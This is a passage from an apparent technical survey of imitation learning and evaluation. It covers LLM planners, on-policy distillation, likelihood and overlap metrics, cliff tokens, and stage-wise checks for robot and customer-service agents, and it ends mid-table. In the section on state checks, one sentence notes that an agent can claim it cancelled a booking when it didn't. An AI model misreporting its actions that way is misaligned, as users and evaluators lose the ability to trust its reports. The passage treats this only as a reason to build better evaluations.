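*Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) used the validator to teach a model the reasons behind each step. The model was first trained on correct and faulty plans, with explanations of why each action was or wasn't allowed. It then wrote its own plans, stating the result of every action, and learned from the validator's feedback. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, the share of valid plans rose from 28% to 94% in Blocksworld and from 11% to 79% in Logistics, a delivery domain.

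The model also improved greatly in Mystery Blocksworld, from 1% to 64%. This domain has the same rules as Blocksworld but disguised names. When the validator reported only whether each action was allowed, without naming the violated precondition, the model reached 49%. Explanations clearly helped, but the best version still scored 30 percentage points lower with disguised names than with the original ones.

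### Does a fine-tuned planner represent the rules?

A model that writes valid plans may have learned which actions the rules allow, or only which sequences are common in its training data. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) tested whether a fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model represents the rules internally. They stopped the model partway through a plan, added each possible next action in turn and recorded the model's internal activations. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these activations, to predict whether the action was allowed.

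The probes were almost perfect from the middle layers upwards, even though the model was trained only on valid plans. Probes for individual facts were less consistent. They detected whether the arm was empty, but were poor at identifying which block was on which.

Emami and colleagues got a different result from the model's output probabilities when they counted how often every allowed action received a higher probability than every forbidden one. How often this happened depended strongly on the training plans, which came from three sources: efficient solutions from a planning program, random sequences of allowed actions, and random sequences that never returned to an earlier state. The table gives the percentages for Blocksworld. All the models trained with three to five blocks, and the last two columns show their results with six.

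| Training plans | All allowed actions ranked above all forbidden ones | Plans with no forbidden action, six blocks | Goal reached, six blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 80 | 72 | 0 |
| Random sequences without returns | 36 | 53 | 53 |
| Efficient solutions | 9 | 64 | 59 |

The model may have learned the rules despite the 9% in the bottom row. Efficient solutions never include actions that are allowed but pointless, so supervised fine-tuning lowers the probability of both these and forbidden actions. A low probability can therefore mean either that an action breaks the rules or that it doesn't help. The probes could still separate forbidden actions from pointless ones.

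With six blocks, the model trained on random sequences followed the rules most often but never reached the goal. Its training plans had at most five steps, so it may not have learned to write plans long enough for taller stacks. With ten blocks, the best of the three models reached the goal in only 6% of problems, although the probes still identified allowed actions well. The probes show that the network contains information about the rules, but Emami and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses that information to choose its actions.

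### Whole demonstrations and single corrections

A developer can also put demonstrations in a model's prompt without changing its parameters. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, measured how often the resulting plans break the rules. In one task, the model had to find a path between two rooms on an 8 × 8 grid. Given only instructions and a map, DeepSeek V3, a model from 2024, wrote paths that left the grid or went through a wall 84% of the time and never reached the goal legally. Adding 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar problems raised its success rate to only 9%.

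Kumar and Cohen argue that a complete solution shows that a path works but not why each move is allowed. Their method uses a simulator to follow the model's path on a training problem and find the first illegal move. It then adds a short example to the prompt that lists the legal moves from that square. After 60 training problems, these examples took up about 2,000 characters, and the model succeeded on 89% of new problems.

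The corrections don't account for all of that gain, because the method also asks the model to write its reasoning in a fixed format resembling a computer program. The format alone gave a success rate of 33%. In Blocksworld, an ordinary prompt with complete solutions gave 32%, the format alone gave 48%, and adding corrections raised that to 66%.

Following the rules was again not enough to reach the goal. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, 46% of the corrected model's plans were legal but only 20% succeeded.

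Asking a language model directly for a plan may also understate what it can contribute. In *GenePlan*, Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and repeatedly improve Python programs that solve planning problems. The programs scored 0.91 on a standard planning measure, close to the 0.93 of leading conventional planners, while a model prompted to reason its way to each plan scored 0.64.

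### Demonstrations with wrong answers

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Shape of Thought* that training a model on wrong answers can improve it. If the model simply learned to reproduce the outcomes of its demonstrations, this training should make it worse. They fine-tuned small models on three kinds of solutions: correct ones written by people, ones from a larger model that ended in the right answer, and ones from the same larger model that ended in a wrong answer. The table gives the best accuracy, in per cent, that Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, reached during training.

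| Task | Human solutions | Model solutions, wrong answer | Model solutions, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown (reach a target number) | none available | 16 | 36 |

On GSM8K, solutions with wrong answers beat the human ones by 11 percentage points. Their lead on MATH is only two points, or about ten problems out of 500, so it is much weaker evidence.

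Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a solution with a wrong answer can contain many correct steps. Supervised fine-tuning treats each token as a separate prediction, so the model can learn from a sound method even if an arithmetic error makes the final answer wrong. The researchers read ten of the larger model's wrong solutions and found only minor faults in six. They also found fundamental flaws in four of ten solutions with the right answer.

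One of those flawed solutions concerned a student who must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. There are ten ways to choose the other three courses, and one of them contains no mathematics, so the answer is nine. The model also got nine, but it did so by adding up three overlapping cases with three choices each, which counted some choices twice.

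The other explanation is that the larger model's writing is easier to learn from because it resembles what the small model would write itself. To test this, Chandra and colleagues had the larger model rephrase the human solutions without changing their content. Accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20%, and from 30% to 37% for a 9-billion-parameter model.

But familiar wording can't make up for bad reasoning. The researchers also had the larger model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false intermediate results, and mixed them in increasing proportions with solutions that reached the right answer. The small model's accuracy on MATH fell from 23% with no flawed solutions in the data to 18% when they made up a quarter of it, 14% at half and 8% when every solution was flawed. The flawed solutions were about as easy for the small model to predict as the good ones,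 so the drop came from their content.

How much a model gains from training on wrong answers also depends on the task. In Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach an exact target, training on solutions with right answers gave more than twice the accuracy of training on solutions with wrong ones.

### Training on the model's own outputs

A student trained only on a teacher's solutions is prone to compounding error, as *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out. Like DAgger, on-policy distillation trains the learner on situations it has reached itself:

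1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote.
3. Each token receives a penalty equal to the logarithm of the student's probability divided by the teacher's.
4. Training adjusts the student to reduce the average penalty.

Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy on answers the teacher wrote. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from teacher to student, estimated from sampled tokens. On-policy distillation minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which is an average over answers the student wrote. With $\pi$ for the student, $\pi^{E}$ for the teacher and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, it is

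$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^{E}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big]$$

Suppose the student correctly calculates that 12 × 3 = 36 and then writes that 12 × 3 + 4 is 41. If the student gives "41" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the penalty is ln 300, or about 5.7 nats. If the student then writes "The answer is 41", the second "41" gets almost no penalty, because the teacher would also give it a high probability after the preceding text.

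Thinking Machines examined a student model's answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as plain arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The largest penalties for disagreeing with the teacher model fell on tokens that started a wrong line of reasoning, while the wrong final answer received none. These penalties help locate a mistake, but they don't measure whether the answer is right. A verifier's reward depends on whether the answer is right, but it is usually one number for the whole attempt, so it doesn't locate the error.

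### Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning

The Qwen3 Technical Report, on a family of open models, compares ways of improving a student model that had already learned from a teacher's solutions. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and all scores are percentages.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's solutions only | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
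| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines found a similar saving. Its student scored 60% on AIME 2024 after supervised fine-tuning, and 70% after on-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts. The company estimates that distillation used between a ninth and a thirtieth of the compute that further supervised fine-tuning would have needed. That estimate relies on its untested projection of 2 million prompts. In both experiments, on-policy distillation followed supervised fine-tuning rather than replacing it.

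Another option is to keep supervised fine-tuning but add the model's own correct solutions to the demonstrations. *RASFT* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems of medium difficulty. The model attempts each problem several times, a verifier checks the final answers, and training uses the correct attempts alongside the expert's solution. The more often the model succeeds, the less weight the expert's solution receives.

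Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model's average score on six benchmarks only from 10.7% to 13.5%, and lowered its score on four of them. The new method raised the average to 27.7%. It reached 25.1% without the model's own solutions, so most of the improvement didn't come from them. The method also gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and limits how far the model moves from its starting point. How closely training follows the expert's exact wording therefore mattered more here than who wrote the solutions.

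### When a better teacher doesn't help

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that on-policy distillation can undo earlier progress. Their student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family that had not had this training but still scored slightly higher. During distillation, the student fell back to roughly its level before reinforcement learning. The same happened when its own earlier version served as the teacher.

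The two teachers differed in size and accuracy, but apparently assigned very similar probabilities to the tokens the student wrote. The student learned to match those probabilities, so it lost the behaviors that had made it better. In a related experiment, a 7-billion-parameter teacher that had been improved through reinforcement learning produced much larger gains than one that had not.

The teacher and student also need to reason in similar ways. When Li and colleagues compared two teachers of about the same ability, the student learned more from the one whose most likely next tokens initially overlapped more with its own. Where the overlap was too small, it helped to first train the student on the teacher's solutions with supervised fine-tuning.

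Even with a suitable teacher, the penalties become less reliable later in a long answer. *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (Zhang, Tian and Zhao, 2026) attributes part of the problem to the student's text, which can be a poor basis for the teacher's judgement. Its method also trains the student on one of several solutions written by the teacher, preferring correct ones and then those closest to the student's reasoning. *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the teacher's solution to a copy of the student, which scores the student's answers. This keeps the scores close to the student's way of writing, and works even if the developer doesn't disclose the teacher's token probabilities.

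On-policy distillation can also transfer form without improving correctness. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) used it to teach a student model to reason more briefly. The student's solutions became shorter, like the teacher's, but it performed about as well as before.

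## Can likelihood and text overlap show whether an answer is correct?

Unit tests or a plan validator can check an answer directly, but many tasks have no such program. Developers then often use two easier measures, text overlap and likelihood. Text overlap is the share of an answer's wording that also appears in a reference answer, and likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to a text. Both give some information about correctness but can't establish it, because a single wrong token can make an answer fail while barely changing either measure.

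### One comparison sign

Suppose a function has to keep scores of 50 or more. The first line below is the reference solution, and the other two are attempted solutions.

```
def passed(scores): return [s for s in scores if s >= 50]
def passed(scores): return [s for s in scores if s > 50]
def passed(scores): return [n for n in scores if not n < 50]
```

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. Given the scores 31, 50 and 72, the third program returns 50 and 72, as the reference does, and passes. The second program returns only 72, so it fails.

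BLEU, an overlap measure from machine translation, puts the two attempts in the opposite order. It computes the share of an answer's single tokens, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. (It also penalises answers that are shorter than the reference, which doesn't matter here.) If each name, number and sign is one token, the failing program scores

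$$\left(\tfrac{17}{18}\cdot\tfrac{15}{17}\cdot\tfrac{13}{16}\cdot\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.86$$

The working program scores only 0.48 because it uses a different variable name and its condition is written as "not less than 50". Unit tests can also miss errors, since the failing program passes every test that doesn't include a score of exactly 50.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found the same problem in programs written by Codex, a GPT model fine-tuned on public Python code. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. The BLEU scores of correct and wrong solutions to the same problem overlapped considerably, and wrong programs often scored higher. The published plots cover only four randomly chosen problems. They show that a higher BLEU score is poor evidence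 that a program works, though not that BLEU is useless.

Some later metrics compare embeddings, which are a neural network's learned numerical representations of the programs, instead of counting shared words. Researchers still judge these metrics against unit tests. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) does so for Python programs from models such as GPT-4, and *MATCH* (2025) does so for programs in four languages. The 2024 paper also treats editing effort as separate from correctness, which fits the example above, where the failing program needs just one more character.

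### Choosing the most probable program

Likelihood was a somewhat better guide when Chen, Tworek and colleagues used it to choose among a model's own answers. A version of Codex further trained on correct functions solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one sample each. Drawing 100 samples per problem and submitting the one with the highest average log-probability per token raised this to 44.5%. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one of the 100 samples passed the tests, so choosing by likelihood achieved about a sixth of the gain possible with perfect selection.

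Choosing programs by total rather than average log-probability could be slightly worse than choosing at random. This is probably because every extra token lowers the total, so the rule favours short programs.

### Confidence and accuracy

Researchers often report likelihood as perplexity, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy per token, so lower is better. It depends on how confident the model is as well as on how often it is right, and Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, separate the two with a simple case. A model answers yes-or-no questions, is right a share $a$ of the time, and always gives its chosen answer the probability $c$. The logarithm of its perplexity is

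$$-a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has an average log loss of 0.50 nats. A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.999 has a worse loss, 0.69, because each mistake adds 6.9 nats to the total. A developer who selects by perplexity would pick the less accurate model.

Veličković and colleagues also looked for this effect during training. They trained a small transformer to determine whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, lower perplexity went closely with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so likelihood was a misleading guide in this task, and checkpoints with worse perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate checkpoint on these longer strings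 had one of the worst perplexities.

### The coverage profile

A model that gives the right answer a low probability may still be useful if a developer can draw many samples and a verifier can pick out a correct one. This procedure, called Best-of-N, works on a prompt as long as the right answer isn't too rare among the model's outputs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure for this purpose, the coverage profile:

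$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim P^{E}}\left[\frac{P^{E}(y\mid x)}{P^{\pi}(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer drawn from the demonstrations, and $P^{E}$ and $P^{\pi}$ are the probabilities of that answer in the demonstrations and under the model. If the demonstrated answers are good, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the probability that a good answer is at least $N$ times rarer under the model than in the demonstrations, so lower values are better.

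The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can improve when the model fits common answers more closely, even if some rare answers become almost impossible. The coverage profile counts only the answers whose ratio exceeds the threshold. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a low coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed with about $N$ samples.

### A better average with worse coverage

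They demonstrated the difference with a small transformer that finds paths through graphs. The prompt lists the connections in a graph with eight intermediate layers of four nodes each, and the model writes a path from start to finish. In six of these layers, only one node leads onwards. In each of the other two, one even-numbered node and one odd-numbered node lead onwards, so there are four valid paths.

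The demonstrations always show one of the four. In 90% of the graphs, the demonstrated path takes even nodes in even layers and odd nodes in odd layers, and in the other 10% it does the opposite. The prompt contains enough information to determine which rule applies, but this was too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning.

The KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning. Coverage improved at first and then got worse, as the model came to favour the common rule and lost the rare one. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose one model follows each rule half the time, and another follows the common rule 90% of the time. The second model has the lowest KL divergence possible for a model that can't tell the graphs apart, but it follows the rare rule less often than the first.

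| | Each rule half the time | Common rule 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.69 nats | 0.33 nats |
| Coverage profile at $N=8$ | 0 | 0.10 |
| Finds the demonstrated path in one sample | 50% | 82% |
| Finds it in at least one of eight samples | 99.6% | 95.7% |

The second model is better for a user who takes the first answer. The first model is better for a developer who can draw eight samples and check them, because the demonstrated path is always at least half as likely under that model as in the data. In the experiment, too, KL divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well for small $N$, and coverage predicted it better for large $N$.

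Coverage also depends less on length. The paper proves that

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^{E}\,\|\,P^{\pi})}{\ln(N/e)}$$

but this bound can be very pessimistic. With a total divergence of 2 nats, bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take more than a billion samples. In a second experiment, the graphs had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers, and a few per cent of them were too hard to learn. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length, because each hard graph added more to the total, while the coverage profile stayed about the same.

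For example, if one kind of answer occurs once in 1,000 demonstrations and is missing from a training set of 500, maximum-likelihood training may give it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but coverage falls by only 1 in 1,000. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that training on log loss can achieve good coverage even when the KL divergence is large, provided the model class can represent the data. Their guarantee applies to the best-fitting model, and they show that plain stochastic gradient descent can still do worse on longer answers.

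Developers usually can't compute either quantity, because both require the probability of each answer in the data. The paper proposes a tournament for choosing between checkpoints. It compares each checkpoint with every other one and counts the held-out answers that are at least $N$ times more probable under the other checkpoint. It then selects the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In the graph experiment, this method selected better checkpoints for Best-of-N than choosing the lowest KL divergence did.

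Like other comparisons with demonstrated text, the coverage profile can penalise a model that solves problems correctly but words its solutions differently. When the reasoning doesn't matter, the researchers suggest measuring only the probability of the final answer.

### One wrong bit in a long text

Averaging a score over a long answer can almost completely hide an error in a single decisive token, as Veličković and colleagues prove for copying strings of bits. Suppose a transformer reliably copies a long string of zeros, and someone changes the last zero to a one. If the prompt is long enough, the change barely alters the model's probabilities, so the model still writes all zeros and gets the last bit wrong.

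If the model gives the correct last bit a probability of 0.001, the average loss over 1,000 bits rises by only 0.007 nats. As the string gets longer, the failed copy's average loss approaches that of a perfect copy. The proof assumes a common type of position encoding and a model that always writes its most probable token. The same pattern appeared in a small transformer and, less cleanly, in Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

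### Perplexity on key tokens

One possible remedy for dilution by averaging is to measure likelihood only on the part of the answer that determines whether it is correct. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for models that read long documents in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* In one of their tests, the model has to find a number on a particular line of a long text. Most of its answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number depends on the document. Perplexity on the number tracked accuracy closely, while perplexity on the rest of the answer was almost unrelated to it.

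Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues find the key tokens with a separate, capable model:

1. The model computes the log-probability of each token given the whole preceding text.
2. It computes the log-probability again given only the last 4,096 tokens.
3. A token counts as key if the full text raises its log-probability by more than 2, which makes it at least 7.4 times as probable.
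4. Its log-probability given the full text must also be above −2, a probability of about 0.14. This removes tokens that are hard to predict in any case.

On the number-finding test, where the correct classification is known, the two conditions together distinguished answer tokens from other tokens with 98.2% accuracy. In government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens gained this much from the earlier text.

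Fang and colleagues then compared models' perplexity on 50 such reports with their scores on three long-document benchmarks. The table gives the correlations, where −1 is ideal.

| Tokens included | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with equal weight | −0.18 | +0.24 | +0.27 |
| All, with more weight on those that gain from the full text | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Key tokens only | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

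Giving the key tokens extra weight helped much less than leaving the other tokens out. An 8-billion-parameter model worked about as well for finding the key tokens as one with 72 billion, but when each model chose its own key tokens, the measure no longer distinguished good models from bad ones.

These results apply to tasks that depend on distant text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that ordinary perplexity on short texts correlates strongly with performance on short tasks, but that the correlation weakens as texts get longer. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested the key-token measure on short chains of reasoning, using a cut-off of 64 or 256 tokens. The measure's rank correlations were 0.62 at best, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity, where 1 is ideal. So a rule that finds the decisive tokens in one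 kind of task can pick the wrong ones in another.

### Cliff tokens

Key-token perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote. Researchers can find out which tokens determine whether the model's own answer is correct by stopping the answer after each token, having the model finish it many times, and counting how often the result is right.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, did this for seven open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote one solution to each of 230 mathematics problems, from school level to competition level. After every token $t$, the model continued from that point 64 times, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer gave an estimated success probability $\hat p_t$. A cliff token is one at which this estimate drops sharply:

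$$\hat p_{t-1}-\hat p_t>0.1+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{64}+\frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{64}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the difference, and 1.645 is the usual multiplier for a one-sided test at the 95% level. The required drop is larger when the estimates are noisier. If the number of successful continuations falls from 13 in 64 to none, the drop is 0.20 and the threshold is 0.18, so the token counts as a cliff. If the number of successful continuations falls from 38 in 64 to 25, the drop is the same but the threshold is 0.24, so the token doesn't count as a cliff.

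One problem asked for the sum of the distinct prime divisors of $A$, where $A$ is the sum of the positive divisors of 500. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model correctly found that $A$ is 1,092, which equals 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. But it wrote the factorisation as 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13, with a 7 in place of the 3. The model could still recover until it wrote that 7, but most continuations after it failed, and the model's final answer was 22 instead of 25. As with the comparison sign, the right and wrong lines are almost identical as text.

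### Resampling before and after the token

If a cliff token contributes to the failure, removing it should help. For each wrong solution that contained a cliff token, Ko and colleagues sampled 64 new continuations from just before the first cliff token and 64 from just after it. The table gives the average share of continuations that reached the right answer on the school-level problems.

| Model | Wrong solutions tested | Restart before the token | Restart after the token |
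|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 31 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

Keeping one token cut Llama-3.1-8B's success rate by more than half, with a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.50 for the difference. The results for the two larger Qwen models are based on four solutions each.

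Some of the flagged tokens were probably noise. Every cliff token showed a drop of at least 0.18 when Ko and colleagues first detected it, but the average drop in the new continuations was smaller for several models and only 0.02 for Qwen3-4B. Testing every token of a long solution will turn up some large drops by chance.

For every solution tested, restarting before the token also produced at least one right answer in 64 attempts. This follows almost directly from the definition of a cliff, which can occur only where the model still had a reasonable chance of success.

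In earlier work from 2025, Zicheng Lin and colleagues looked for critical tokens, at which the success probability has reached zero and after which it stays below 0.05. Restarting before the first cliff token recovered more solutions than restarting before the critical token in 18 of 19 comparisons. Restarting before the critical token may be too late, because that token marks the point where the solution is already lost.

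### Recovery, and errors in plain sight

A solution that contains a cliff token can still succeed. Of the 358 solutions with at least one, 116 (32.4%) reached the right answer. On one competition problem, a Qwen model's success probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. The probability then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

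Neither cliff in that solution occurred at the visible mistake, a miscalculated value of 443. A person who marks the first false statement in a solution may therefore miss the point where the model's chances fell.

Across the seven models, 38% to 82% of cliff tokens were the model's most probable choice, compared with at least 95% of tokens in general. Always choosing the most probable token would therefore avoid only some cliffs. For Qwen3-8B, 17 cliff tokens came from sampling a less probable option, and substituting the most probable one raised the success probability in 15 of these cases.

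Nearly half of Qwen3-8B's cliff tokens were near-certain top choices, typically with a probability above 99%. Such a token adds almost nothing to the answer's perplexity. A developer searching for improbable tokens would miss it, even though it did more damage than the tokens around it.

These near-certain cliffs were also hard to train away. Ko and colleagues trained three models to prefer a better token at each cliff, and the average probability of the near-certain cliff tokens fell by at most 0.06 percentage points. Training on the less certain top choices worked better, raising Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 48.1% to 50.8% on competition problems and from 82.2% to 84.6% on school problems. This training adjusted only about 21,000 token positions, while a method based on critical tokens adjusted 3.2 million and reached 84.7% on the same school problems.

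### The cost of finding them

Finding the cliff tokens took far more computation than writing the solutions. With 64 continuations from every position, a 1,000-token solution requires generating about 32 million tokens, and doubling its length quadruples the work. The analysis of 1,610 solutions used 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about two and a half hours per solution. Checking only every fourth position uses less computation, but it found just 41% of the cliff tokens, partly because a drop and a recovery between two checks cancel out.

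The method also requires the right answer in advance, so it can locate where a known failure began but can't judge a new answer. And it finds nothing when a problem is too hard for the model from the start, because the success probability is never high enough to drop sharply. In all 30 of Llama-3.2-1B's wrong solutions to the 2025 competition problems, that probability never reached 0.05.

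## Which evaluations reveal failures at critical steps?

An evaluation reveals failures at critical steps if the policy acts on its own and a program checks each task requirement separately. Evaluators can write the requirements as checks on the state of the world, run the policy many times and record where each attempt first fails. They can then repeat the test in conditions the demonstrations didn't cover. The checks need testing too, because those in widely used benchmarks have often been wrong.

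### Requirements as checks on state

Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, wrote such checks for a simulated robot that picks up a parcel, turns it by 90 degrees and slides it into an open-fronted holder. An attempt has to pass them in order:

1. Grasp: the parcel has risen by at least 20 millimetres while the thumb and another finger each press on it with more than 1 newton.
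2. Lift: the parcel is 60 millimetres above the table.
3. Turn: its orientation is within 15 degrees of the target, and still is just before insertion.
4. Insertion: its centre is at least 50 millimetres inside the holder.
5. Release: the fingers have pressed with less than 0.5 newtons for at least 0.1 seconds.
6. Settling: the parcel stays in the holder, almost still, for 0.4 seconds and ends within 10 degrees of the right orientation.

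These checks concern the parcel and the forces on it, so the hand doesn't have to follow the expert's path.

The same approach works for software agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents on requests such as returns and flight changes. After each conversation with a simulated customer, a program compares the database with the one correct outcome and checks the agent's messages for required facts.

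A correct database doesn't prove that the agent followed the rules, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. An agent might process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's policy but produces the same database. To catch this, the checker also needs a record of the conversation. However, an agent can say it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the final state overrule the agent's messages whenever both bear on a requirement.

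Some tasks let the policy make a choice that affects what it must do later. In one task from *Robocasa-Mem* (2026), the robot may put sugar in either of two cups but must later select the same cup. The checker records which cup got the sugar and passes the later step only if the robot selects that cup, regardless of which cup the expert used.

### Where attempts stop

Two policies can have the same success rate but need different repairs. Suppose each must grasp a mug, turn it upright and hang it on a hook, and each succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts.

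| Stage | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Grasps the mug | 42 of 100 (42%) | 98 of 100 (98%) |
| Turns it upright | 41 of 42 (98%) | 95 of 98 (97%) |
| Hangs it on the hook | 40 of 41 (98%) | 40 of 95 (42%) |
| Attempts that first failed at grasping, turning, hanging | 58, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 55 |

Each percentage is based only on the attempts that reached that stage. Policy A rarely fails once it has the mug, so its developers should work on grasping. Policy B grasps the mug almost every time but usually misses the hook. If the hanging rate were based on all 100 attempts, it would be 40% for both policies, and policy A would seem to have trouble with the hook as well.

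As with critical steps, multiplying these rates gives the overall success rate. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a navigation benchmark, notes that a stage's rate is undefined, not zero, if no attempt reaches it. *DuoBench* (2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, calls the stage with the lowest rate the bottleneck. Leaving the resting pose should count as a separate stage, since Cowling's robot arm often failed there.

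The first failed check shows where an attempt stopped, but *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) warns that it doesn't show when the attempt started to go wrong. For example, Policy B may miss the hook because it grasped the mug at a bad angle.

Testing stages separately doesn't replace running the whole task. *DexArena* (2026) ran single-stage policies one after another without resetting the scene, and success was low on most tasks. A robot did better on a five-step drinks task in *Task-Critical Part Alignment Improves Imitation of Object Interactions* (Hadjivelichkov, Ægidius and colleagues, 2026). It completed the whole sequence in 5 of 10 runs, close to the 51.2% predicted from its success rates on the separate steps. But ten runs leave a 95% interval of 24% to 76%, so the close agreement may be luck.

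### Signed margins for order and prohibitions

Signal temporal logic extends the linear temporal logic used in the soup task to measured quantities. It gives each requirement a margin that is positive if the attempt meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) used these margins to rank demonstrations, and evaluators can calculate them for rollouts in the same way.

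Suppose a robot must always keep a cup's tilt below 20 degrees. The margin is the smallest distance from the limit at any time:

$$\rho=\min_t\big(20^\circ-\text{tilt}(t)\big)$$

An attempt with a peak tilt of 18 degrees has a margin of +2, and one with a peak of 23 has a margin of −3. The second attempt broke the rule, but its average tilt could be the same as the first's or even lower.

For "eventually", the margin is the maximum over time instead of the minimum. For several requirements joined by "and", it is the smallest of their margins. An order of events needs "until", where $\varphi$ must hold at every moment before $\psi$ does:

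$$\rho(\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi)=\max_{t'}\min\Big\{\rho_\psi(t'),\ \min_{t<t'}\rho_\varphi(t)\Big\}$$

For example, a gripper may have to press on a cup with more than 2 newtons until the cup is less than 1 centimetre above the table.

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the cup (cm) | 20 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Grip force, careful release (N) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Grip force, early release (N) | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

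Both attempts end in the same state, with the cup on the table and the gripper open. The careful release has a margin of +1, but the early release has a margin of −2 because the grip force was 2 newtons too low while the cup was still 4 centimetres above the table.

The +1 margin is in centimetres and the −2 margin is in newtons. An evaluator can compare them by dividing each by a tolerance suited to the task. Puranic and colleagues suggest limiting margins to similar ranges before adding them. But in a sum, a wide margin on one requirement can make up for breaking another, so the minimum margin is safer for a pass-or-fail verdict.

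A margin is only as accurate as the measurements used to calculate it. A sensor that takes ten readings a second can miss a jolt that lasts a twentieth of a second, because the jolt can fall between two readings.

### Changing the speed

Enwerem and colleagues tested whether policies keep up with their expert as the parcel task speeds up. The expert, a scripted program, recorded demonstrations at speeds from half to twice normal, varying only the speed of the motion after the grasp. The table shows successes in 100 rollouts. The three ACT policies learned from the same demonstrations and differ only in their randomly set initial parameters.

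| Policy | Normal speed | 1.5 times | Double speed |
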